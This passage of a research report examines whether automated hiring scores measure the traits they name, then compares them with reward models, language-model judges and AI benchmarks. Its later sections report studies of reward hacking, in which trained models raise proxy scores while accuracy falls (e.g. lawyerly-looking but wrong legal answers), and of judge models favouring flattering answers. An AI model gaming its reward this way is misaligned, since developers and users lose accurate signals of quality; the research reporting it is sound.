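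The researchers trained separate models on words, voice and video images, and another on all three, then selected the top tenth by each model's scores. They used the adverse impact ratio to compare groups' selection rates, dividing the lower rate by the higher. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below .80 as a warning sign, under the four-fifths rule.

| | Words | Voice | Face and movement | All three |
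|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with raters | .45 | .35 | .16 | .46 |
| Correlation for women minus correlation for men | .04 | .07 | .15 | .09 |
| Adverse impact ratio | .87 | .87 | .52 | .76 |

The visual model was the least accurate, and its results were the least equal across groups. Adding voice and images to words raised the correlation by only .01 and lowered the ratio from .87 to .76.

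The ratios are uncertain because only about 52 people made the top tenth. Picking 52 of the 524 at random would give an average ratio of about .82, since a random pick rarely includes exactly as many men as women. Random picks would give a ratio of .76 or less about 30% of the time, but .52 or less only about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence against the visual model and weak evidence against the combined one. Booth and colleagues averaged each figure over 100 runs, but all the runs used the same people, so averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty from who happened to take part.

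Their other paper compared men and women on seven qualities, using mock interviews with 511 students. The table gives the men's average minus the women's, in standard deviations, so a negative number means women scored higher.

| | Raters | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −.13 | −.22 |
| Openness | −.13 | −.39 |
| Emotional stability | .36 | .66 |
| Conscientiousness | −.34 | −.61 |
| Extraversion | −.09 | −.49 |
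| Perceived intelligence | −.06 | −.29 |
| Hireability | −.11 | −.37 |

Every gap grew, partly because the machine's scores were less spread out. They ran from about 3 to 6, while the raters used 1 to 7. If the spread was half as wide, a gap of the same number of points would be twice as large in standard deviations. This could explain nearly all the growth for conscientiousness and emotional stability, but not for extraversion, where the gap became more than five times as large.

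When an employer ranks candidates, the standardised gap between groups affects who is selected, whatever caused it. A model that distinguishes poorly between individuals gives them scores close to the average, so any cue associated with being a man or a woman has more influence on the ranking. The top tenth by the machine's hireability scores included 11% of the women and 8% of the men, which makes the men's selection rate about .7 of the women's. About 15 men were selected, compared with 19 if the rates had been equal, so chance could explain this result.

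The gaps in the raters' scores are harder to interpret. The raters scored the women as more conscientious, and selecting the top tenth on those ratings would already have produced a ratio of .36. The women may have been more conscientious, or the raters may have expected them to be. Neither paper has a measure of conscientiousness from outside the interview that could show which explanation is right.

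### Two attempts at a remedy

A model can infer a candidate's sex from other data even when sex is left out. In the matched sample, given a randomly chosen man and woman, a model using only voice measurements correctly identified which was which 99% of the time, compared with 73% for a model using only words.

Booth and colleagues therefore removed the features that best predicted sex until the rest predicted it no better than chance. This eliminated about a third of the word features, 94% of the voice features and nearly all the visual ones. For the combined model, the difference in accuracy between men and women disappeared and the adverse impact ratio rose from .76 to .87, but the correlation with the raters' scores fell from .46 to .38. Some of the removed features had evidently helped to predict both the ratings and the person's sex.

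They also standardised each feature separately for men and women, which slightly widened the accuracy gap and raised the combined model's ratio only to .81. An American employer couldn't use this method anyway, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting test scores by sex or race.

### HireVue's group comparisons

Those experiments used volunteers, whereas the transcript-only scores in *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* came from real applicants. The differences between groups were small. In the sample used to build the models, the gaps by sex, race and age ranged from −.14 to .06 standard deviations. In four of the samples used to test job performance, the gaps by sex and race ranged from −.20 to .10, and 12 of the 14 confidence intervals included zero.

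These results are partly due to HireVue penalising group differences in training. Two psychologists chose the strength of the penalty, accepting slightly less agreement with the human raters. The human ratings of the same interviews also differed little between groups, which makes it less likely that the penalty masked a large gap. But such a penalty pushes averages together whether or not the groups really differ, and the invented example above shows that bias can exist even when averages are equal.

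Liff and colleagues didn't have the applicants' own reports of their sex, race and age for the training sample, so they used software that guessed these from still images of the videos. Its reported accuracy was 99% for sex, 91% for age group and 87% for race or ethnicity. Wrong guesses make groups look more alike. If 13% of each of two equally large groups were assigned to the other, a true gap of .19 would appear as .14. The categories also left out disability and first language.

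Whether a gap of .20 is small depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the employer sets a passing score that half of one group meets. About 42% of a group that averages .20 lower will also pass, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If only the top tenth of the first group passes, about 7% of the other group will, and the ratio of about .69 violates the rule.

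### Accents and dialects

An accent can affect a transcript-only score most obviously by causing speech recognition errors. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. On average the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Errors were more common for people whose speech had more features of African American English. These systems are several generations old, so the rates have probably changed.

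That study measured transcripts, which are one input to a score. In 2024, Louis Hickman, Markus Langer and colleagues examined the scores themselves. They transcribed two sets of mock interviews both by hand and with commercial speech recognition, then trained and tested scoring models on each version. The commercial services made more errors for some groups, including people who spoke English as a second language, but this did not produce meaningful bias in the interview scores.

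One likely reason is that a score depends on hundreds of words, so even many scattered errors may barely change it. This is reassuring about group averages, but less so about a candidate whose speech the software can barely transcribe, since a few such people hardly affect an average. It also doesn't apply to models that score the sound of the voice directly, where an accent can matter even if the transcript is perfect.

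### Autistic and non-autistic faces

Disability is harder to study because employers rarely know which applicants are disabled, and because disabilities differ so much. *Mismatching Expressions* (2026) examines one possible source of bias. The researchers used a phone's depth camera to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness, both silently and while saying a sentence. They transferred the movements to a single computer-generated face so that differences in face shape wouldn't affect the results. They also accounted for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that is common among autistic people.

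At the peak of the silent expressions, the groups differed on two of 44 facial movements for anger and one for sadness, but on 20 for happiness. The autistic participants smiled less strongly, with less narrowing of the eyes. When posing anger, they lowered their eyebrows less and used their mouths more.

Nobody in this study received a hiring score. But Hickman's extraversion models gave higher scores for smiling, so an autistic candidate might score lower than an equally outgoing non-autistic one. To test this, researchers would need to record natural expressions instead of posed ones, run both groups' interviews through a scoring model, and compare people whose friends or colleagues describe them as equally outgoing.

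### When US law asks for evidence

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an American employer can be liable for unintended discrimination. If a hiring practice has an adverse impact, meaning it selects one protected group at a markedly lower rate than another, the employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact.

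Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the Guidelines, an employer can prove that a test is valid by showing that its scores correlate with job performance, that it is a sample of the work itself, or that it measures a construct that matters for the job. The employer can't use the work-sample argument for tests of traits such as personality, leadership or judgement, or offer a vendor's promotional literature in place of evidence.

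This does require evidence of validity, but it has two large gaps. First, it usually applies only when selection rates differ between groups. A program that returned random numbers would select every group at about the same rate in the long run, so an employer could use it to reject people for years without having to justify it. Second, an employer who can show that a score correlates with performance doesn't also have to show that it measures the trait it is named after. HireVue's average correlation of .24 is the sort of evidence the Guidelines call for, and it would help to defend a "composure" score that measured fluency.

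Federal policy has moved sharply against this framework since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects liability based on unequal outcomes. In February 2026 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department whether the rules on unintended discrimination were constitutional as the agency applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered on June 9 that they were not, and that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) links these events to the executive order.

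The DOJ opinion treats unequal outcomes as a way to detect intentional discrimination. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an employer would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. The opinion also rejects the EEOC's requirements for validation studies, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).

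On July 31, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the Guidelines. It still requires selection methods to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

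National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. It guides federal agencies, but courts can disagree with it. Employers therefore still have a reason to collect evidence of validity, although the federal government is less likely to ask for it.

Supporters of the change argue that the threat of liability pushes employers to manage their numbers by race. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate. HireVue's training penalty may be an example of what worries the department, since it alters a model specifically to reduce differences between groups. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, makes the opposite case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows thinks the question for any screening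 device under the 1964 act is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" and that civil rights law is one of the few tools available for asking it of AI.

Both arguments concern race and sex more than measurement. An employer could answer Burrows's question for every score it uses, whatever its selection rates, without having to adjust those rates for any group.

Disabled applicants have a separate protection that comes closer to requiring construct validity. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to give tests in a way that reflects the skill or aptitude a test "purports to measure", and not an applicant's impaired senses, speech or manual skills, unless the test is meant to measure those. If a deaf applicant scores badly on a test of teamwork because the software can't follow her speech, the employer can't answer her complaint by showing that scores correlate with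 job performance among hearing employees.

### The European ban and the rules beside it

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned, on scientific grounds, AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates as well as employees.

Recital 44 gives the reasons, citing serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems. It states that expressions of emotion vary considerably between cultures and situations, and even within one person, and lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings. These are three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues used to assess facial expressions. The recital also cites the risk of discrimination and the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

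A personality score may still be legal. The act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Its examples of emotions include happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction, but not conscientiousness, which is a lasting tendency. The act also allows software to detect an obvious smile or a raised voice, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from them. The Commission's guidelines exclude analysis of written text from the ban because text isn't biometric data.

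The legal status of a "composure" score could depend on how the software produces it. A model that detects nervousness in a candidate's face and lowers her score for it is inferring an emotion. A model that goes straight from facial movements to a composure score, without labelling any feeling, is harder to classify, though the scientific objection is just as strong. A model that uses only the transcript would probably fall outside the ban on inferring emotions.

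The act classes AI systems for evaluating job candidates as high-risk even if the ban doesn't cover them, whether they use faces or only words. Their developers have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation, state how accurate the system is and let people oversee it. But developers normally assess their own compliance, and "accuracy" in the act doesn't clearly mean that a score matches the trait it is named after, so a vendor could instead report close agreement with its own raters.

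These duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve a postponement, or the original date applies. The proposal concerned the high-risk duties and left the ban on inferring emotions at work in force.

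### What the profession asks for

Psychologists' standards are stricter than either legal system about what a score means. In January 2023 SIOP published recommendations on validating and using AI-based assessments for hiring. Under these recommendations, scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when people retake the assessment, relate clearly to the job and be fair to the people assessed. Developers should also document their decisions well enough for someone else to check them.

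These recommendations apply whether or not selection rates differ, so the random-number program would fail them. They build on SIOP's broader principles for personnel selection and on the joint testing standards, under which a difference between group averages is a reason to look for bias but doesn't prove it. An adverse impact ratio therefore can't replace a study of measurement bias.

But SIOP can't make vendors follow its recommendations. They have the most force when a court, regulator or large customer uses them as a standard, and an employer could do so by requiring the relevant studies before buying the software.

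### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit. To apply for promotion to a seasonal manager's job, she had to take a HireVue video interview. According to the complaint, she asked for human-generated captions because automatic ones are less reliable, and Intuit refused. She didn't get the job, and she received feedback to practise "active listening".

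The complaint alleges discrimination based on disability and race. It argues that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and speakers of some dialects, so the software would probably have underrated her answers. If so, this would be measurement bias in an actual promotion decision, and the feedback would have described the software's difficulty as hers.

Both companies deny the allegations. Intuit said they were entirely without merit and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the complaint was mistaken about the technology because Intuit had not used HireVue's AI-based assessment in the interview. A complaint to these agencies is a request for an investigation and doesn't establish what happened.

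If HireVue is right that no machine scored her, the case is about captions and the judgement of whoever watched the video. An applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage with any evaluator. A candidate who records answers on a vendor's website sees the same screen whether a recruiter or a model will score them. Without the employer's records, she can't tell which did, let alone whether the score was biased.

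## What the case shows about machines trained to judge human qualities

When an interview score is biased, the bias often comes from the people whose ratings trained the model. The same can happen with any learned evaluator, a model that scores people or outputs after learning from examples of human judgement or by following a prompt. Companies also use such models to grade essays and score other AI systems' answers. Researchers can run experiments on AI systems that nobody could run on job applicants, and these experiments help show whether the problems with interview scores are limited to interviews.

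### What a model keeps from its raters

Suppose several people watch a candidate's interview and rate her conscientiousness. Each rating has three parts:

rating = trait + shared bias + noise

The trait is her true level of conscientiousness. Shared bias is anything else that shifts all the raters' scores in the same direction, such as a tendency to rate fluent speakers higher. Noise is whatever affects only one rater's score on one day.

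The model receives only the recordings and the ratings, never the separate parts. Training pushes its score towards the average rating that people with similar recordings get. Over enough people the noise averages out to zero, which leaves

score ≈ average trait given the recording + average shared bias given the recording

If three similar recordings have ratings of 4, 5 and 6, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 5. If every rater adds a point for fluency, the ratings become 5, 6 and 7, and the best prediction is 6. Another ten thousand recordings rated the same way would make the estimate of 6 more precise but would not move it closer to 5.

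Adding raters has the same limit. In this invented example, the trait and the raters' shared bias are unrelated and have equal variance across people, and one rater's noise has as much variance as the two combined.

| Raters per candidate | Correlation between two such panels | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .50 |
| 4 | .80 | .63 |
| 16 | .94 | .69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .71 |

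The panels end up agreeing perfectly, although half the variance in their ratings is bias. Someone who saw only the middle column would think the measurement had become excellent.

Averaging ratings leaves a bias in place only if the raters share it. If some raters favour fluent speakers and others distrust them, the two tendencies partly cancel, so a mixed panel is better than a larger panel of similar people. The undergraduates who rated Hickman's student interviews may well have had much the same idea of what a careful person sounds like.

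### From score to rating to self-report

The earlier estimates of how the scores in Hickman and colleagues relate to self-reports covered only extraversion and conscientiousness. Averaged over all five traits, the score correlates .37 with the interviewers' rating in new samples, and the rating correlates about .21 with the self-report. If the rating were the only link between the score and the self-report, their correlation would be

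.37 × .21 ≈ .08

which is less than 1% of the variance.

"The only link" is a strong assumption, because it means that among people with the same rating, the score is unrelated to the self-report. This is doubtful because the ratings contain noise, which lowers both correlations, and the real link may be the impression that the raters share. Dividing .08 by the reliability of the averaged ratings, about .67, to correct for the noise gives about .12.

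The machine scores also contained information that the self-reports and interviewer ratings lacked. In the sample of 432 students, adding the machine scores explained a further 2–3% of the variance in high-school grades and 6–7% in mathematics test scores. It isn't clear that this information was about the personality traits the scores were meant to measure, since much of the improvement in predicting mathematics scores came from lower results among students whom the model scored as extraverted or agreeable.

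Self-report is also an imperfect standard. If self-reports correlated .70 with the true trait, and their errors were unrelated to the machine score, the score would correlate .11 to .17 with the trait instead of .08 to .12. The .08 is therefore a rough estimate of how closely the scores agree with people's descriptions of themselves, not a measure of the scores' validity.

### When the score becomes a target

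So far the candidates have done nothing to raise their scores. Suppose a model has learned to score interviews like this:

score = 0.3 × trait + 0.6 × fluency

Trait and fluency are measured in standard deviations and are uncorrelated. The score correlates .45 with the trait, which would be a respectable result in a validity study. If a candidate takes a course that raises her fluency by 1.5 units but leaves her conscientiousness unchanged, her score rises by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. That is as much as it would rise if her trait increased by three units (0.3 × 3 = 0.9), and only about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average on a trait. The course would move an average candidate to the 91st percentile of scores.

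This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Donald Campbell, who helped devise the multitrait-multimethod matrix, published similar ideas in 1969.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a division of Goodhart's law into four effects, all of which can occur in hiring. In the regressional effect, the people with the highest scores are partly lucky, so they turn out less good than their scores suggest. The causal effect occurs when people change something that goes with a high score but doesn't produce the quality, as in the fluency course. The extremal effect occurs outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may be better up to three minutes, but a model that learned this might also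 reward a candidate who talks for twenty. The adversarial effect occurs when someone deliberately exploits the measure, such as a candidate who reads out phrases she knows the model rewards.

### Reward models

The developers of a chatbot want helpful answers, but nobody can define helpfulness well enough to write a program that measures it. They therefore show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. A reward model, usually a language model modified to output a number, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard formula is

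P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so an answer that is one point ahead should win about 73% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it again and again towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers push this too far. Human labels were too expensive for their experiment, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of these labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. For best-of-n sampling,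 the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

More labels and larger reward models made the problem milder. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the amount of optimisation, whichever is smaller. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 would double the logarithm and so raise the achievable gain by only about 41%.

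The labels in both experiments had no bias, because the gold model's scores counted as the truth. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw happened because the smaller models didn't learn to predict those scores accurately, especially for unusual answers. Bias in human labels would be an additional problem, which they acknowledge their method can't capture. For instance, labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

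*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in applying a standard from faults in the standard itself. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using rewards from a language model that checked each answer against a written list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models reviewed the checker's decisions. When a weak checker graded the medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

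Using a better checker didn't improve the answers overall. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. In the criteria the researchers analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised it for being wrong or bloated. In Messick's terms, the criteria left out important parts of the construct, which allowed training to raise the model's score while those parts got worse.

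The closest parallel to the fluency course is a model trained to reason about law, described in *Better Call Reward* (2026). After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, and an index of how lawyerly they looked rose from .84 to .98. But its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

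None of this makes a decline inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the top one does no harm. An error becomes dangerous when it favours a behaviour that optimisation can increase, such as adding citations.

### Language models as judges

Training a reward model takes thousands of labels, but a general language model can act as a judge with only a prompt describing what to assess. Some developers now also score interviews this way. Researchers have more often shown these judges to be reliable than valid.

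Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. Two models had a test–retest reliability above .95 but favoured answers because of their position. One of these, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time. None of the 21 models showed more than a tiny preference for longer answers, which corrects an older criticism.

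A judge can ignore position and length and still miss what it is supposed to assess. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test suggested earlier for interviews, in which something that should affect the verdict is changed. Seven judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others made a claim broader or more certain, and human annotators confirmed which edits should alter the verdict. At settings where the judges correctly ignored 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, they responded to only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They were better at detecting when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain.

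Chen and colleagues also found a weakness in the data that people use to validate judges. A simple program that used only surface features of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular test set. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing the content.

Models can be more biased than the people who trained them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then compared which versions people and models chose. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases. Three commercial models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

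Part of the cause may be how models turn averages into choices. In the data used to train the reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. A model that learned this slight preference would score the jargon version slightly higher whenever two answers were otherwise equal, and so choose it every time. Its choices would exaggerate people's preference even though its scores reflected that preference accurately. The same thing can happen in hiring if an employer always takes the candidate with the higher score, however small the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the disagreement to 32.5% by retraining the reward models on examples in which the rewritten answer lost.

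In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and check factual answers. They found the models broadly trustworthy in aggregate. The design of the prompt rarely affected accuracy, but a more detailed prompt lowered the models' leniency by 28.9 percentage points. These tasks have fairly clear answers, which may explain why the models did better on them than on judging qualities such as helpfulness.

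### Do AI benchmarks measure what they are named after?

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure an ability such as reasoning. An AI system's "reasoning" score on a benchmark needs the same kind of evidence as a candidate's "composure" score. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought construct validity into the study of computer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists the seven components of Jacobs and Wallach's framework. The table applies them to an interview score and a reward model.

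| Component of validity | Conscientiousness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Do high-scoring answers look helpful? |
| Content | Does it cover finishing work as well as planning it? | Does it cover accuracy as well as completeness? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with colleagues' accounts? | Does it agree with users' success at their tasks? |
| Discriminant | Is it distinct from extraversion? | Is it distinct from length and flattery? |
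| Predictive | Does it predict missed deadlines? | Does it predict repeated requests for the same help? |
| Hypothesis | Is it higher among older adults, as in questionnaires? | Do experts' answers score above beginners'? |
| Consequential | What happens to applicants when employers use it? | What happens to a chatbot trained on it? |

Benchmark developers often skip this work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use convenient numbers, so a model's success on it wouldn't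 predict how well the model handles large ones. (The reviewers' own judgements had only moderate agreement, .52 on a chance-corrected scale, when two of them coded the same article.)

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) traces much of the problem to the lack of a precise definition. Social scientists start with a broad idea, agree on a precise definition, build an instrument and then take measurements. Machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the idea to the instrument. Vendors who go from "problem solving" to a set of expert ratings risk skipping the definition too.

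Chehbouni and colleagues show how a construct can change while its name stays the same. In SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries, "fluency" meant well-written, grammatical sentences. Later researchers used these ratings to check language-model judges, but one team added word choice to the definition and another gave the judge no definition. Some also changed the rating scale. A correlation between the judge's fluency scores and the raters' scores is hard to interpret when the two had different instructions.

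Differences between systems can also be too small to trust, just as most of the difference between two of a candidate's HireVue scores was noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that several benchmarks scored by language models can't reliably detect differences smaller than 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, but the median improvement researchers reported was 0.28 points. As a remedy, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes looking across groups of benchmarks for convergent and discriminant evidence, the two kinds Campbell and Fiske called for.

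### Human judges have similar faults

Employers who stop using a machine will usually go back to human judges, who also respond to fluency and let one good impression raise their other ratings (the halo effect). In Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 language models scored 2,377 student essays, with no credible evidence of a larger halo effect than among trained human raters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that language-model judges were more self-consistent than human experts. It is therefore more useful to compare a machine with the people who would otherwise do the scoring, on the same interviews and against the same outside measure, than with an ideal judge.

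But consistent scores can still be wrong. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores from one model made them stable but not as accurate as a second trained human's, and concluded that repetition makes a biased score more precise without removing the bias. The models also varied far more in strictness than trained people did. Their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although their correlations with human scores were all between .47 and .56. An employer with a fixed pass mark could reject most candidates with one model and accept most with another.

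The number of people one judge affects also matters. Suppose a good candidate has a 50% chance of wrongful rejection at each of five employers. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is about 3%. If all five use the same model, and any mistake it makes about her accent is repeated at every employer, the chance is 50%. Human interviewers share prejudices too, so the real difference is smaller. But *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that language models from the same family disagree much less with one another than models from different families do, so employers that buy from different vendors may still make similar mistakes if the vendors' products use related models.

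Some of these faults are easier to repair in a machine than in a human interviewer. Halo fell by half when Sunkavalli asked for each quality in a separate request, whereas an interviewer can't forget a candidate's last answer before judging the next one. Calibration needed only 30 to 100 essays with human scores to correct most of what it could.

### When the rating is the construct

For some qualities, there is no difference between the rating and the trait. A comedian is funny if audiences laugh. If a hotel wants to know how pleasant guests will find a candidate for receptionist, it needs to predict the average guest's opinion. A preference for warm voices isn't a bias in that case, because it is part of what the hotel is measuring. The same applies to a chatbot's tone if the aim is only to please its users.

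This defence covers only scores that meet three conditions. The raters have to be the right people, and undergraduates watching a seven-minute video are a poor substitute for hotel guests. They also have to be judging the right impression, since someone who charms strangers may exhaust the people who work with her every day. Finally, the score's name has to match what the raters judged. A vendor can use strangers' ratings to support a score called "likeability as judged by strangers", but not one called "dependability", because a person whom everyone considers dependable may still fail to turn up.

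Optimising for a predicted rating can cause problems even when the rating itself is the construct being measured. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's score was defined as the truth, and it still fell once optimisation had gone far enough. A model of guests' opinions only approximates those opinions, and candidates or developers can exploit the difference.

### Choosing people is different from training a model

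An employer usually picks from a limited number of people, whereas reinforcement learning changes a chatbot over thousands of steps to raise its score. The evidence on reward models therefore exaggerates the danger for ordinary hiring. In the fluency example, an employer who takes the top tenth of uncoached candidates gets people who are, on average, 1.57 standard deviations above the mean in fluency and 0.78 above it in the trait. Being more selective would raise both further. The score is an inefficient way to select for the trait, but people who score higher still tend to have more of it, and only coaching removes that relationship.

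Hiring the highest-scoring of 10 applicants is like best-of-10 sampling, which corresponds to d = 1.2 in Gao's formula. The largest test in Gao's paper chose the best of 60,000 answers, with d at about 3.2, and few employers select from so many applicants. But candidates can also change their behaviour. Practice software that shows them their scores lets them learn what raises those scores, as reinforcement learning does, though more slowly.

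A good overall correlation can hide how poorly a judge selects among candidates. Landesberg (2026, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*) tested a judge whose scores correlated .47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When the judge chose the best of four answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. Much of the .47 reflected differences between prompts, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt was only .27. A vendor could make the same mistake by pooling applicants for different jobs. If engineers score higher than cleaners and also get better performance ratings, the pooled correlation will look good, but it won't help an employer choose between two engineers.

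In a test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly, instead of scoring each one separately, raised the figure from 21% to 61%. Employers could try this with interviews, although 100 applicants would make 4,950 pairs to compare.

The problems carry over to hiring more easily than the remedies do. An AI developer can collect fresh human labels as the chatbot changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k such rounds raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k. An employer waits months for one performance record on each person it hires, and usually gets none for the people it rejects. Developers can also check some answers directly, by running a program or verifying a calculation, and can discard a badly scored answer without harming anyone.

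Judgments of interview candidates are easier to check than judgments of AI systems, because candidates have lives outside the recording. Former colleagues know whether they met deadlines, and psychologists have spent decades working out what conscientiousness should and shouldn't correlate with. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a quality that AI benchmarks measure without an agreed definition. Until researchers agree on what would count as outside evidence of harmlessness, they can check a score mainly against more ratings, which may share its bias.
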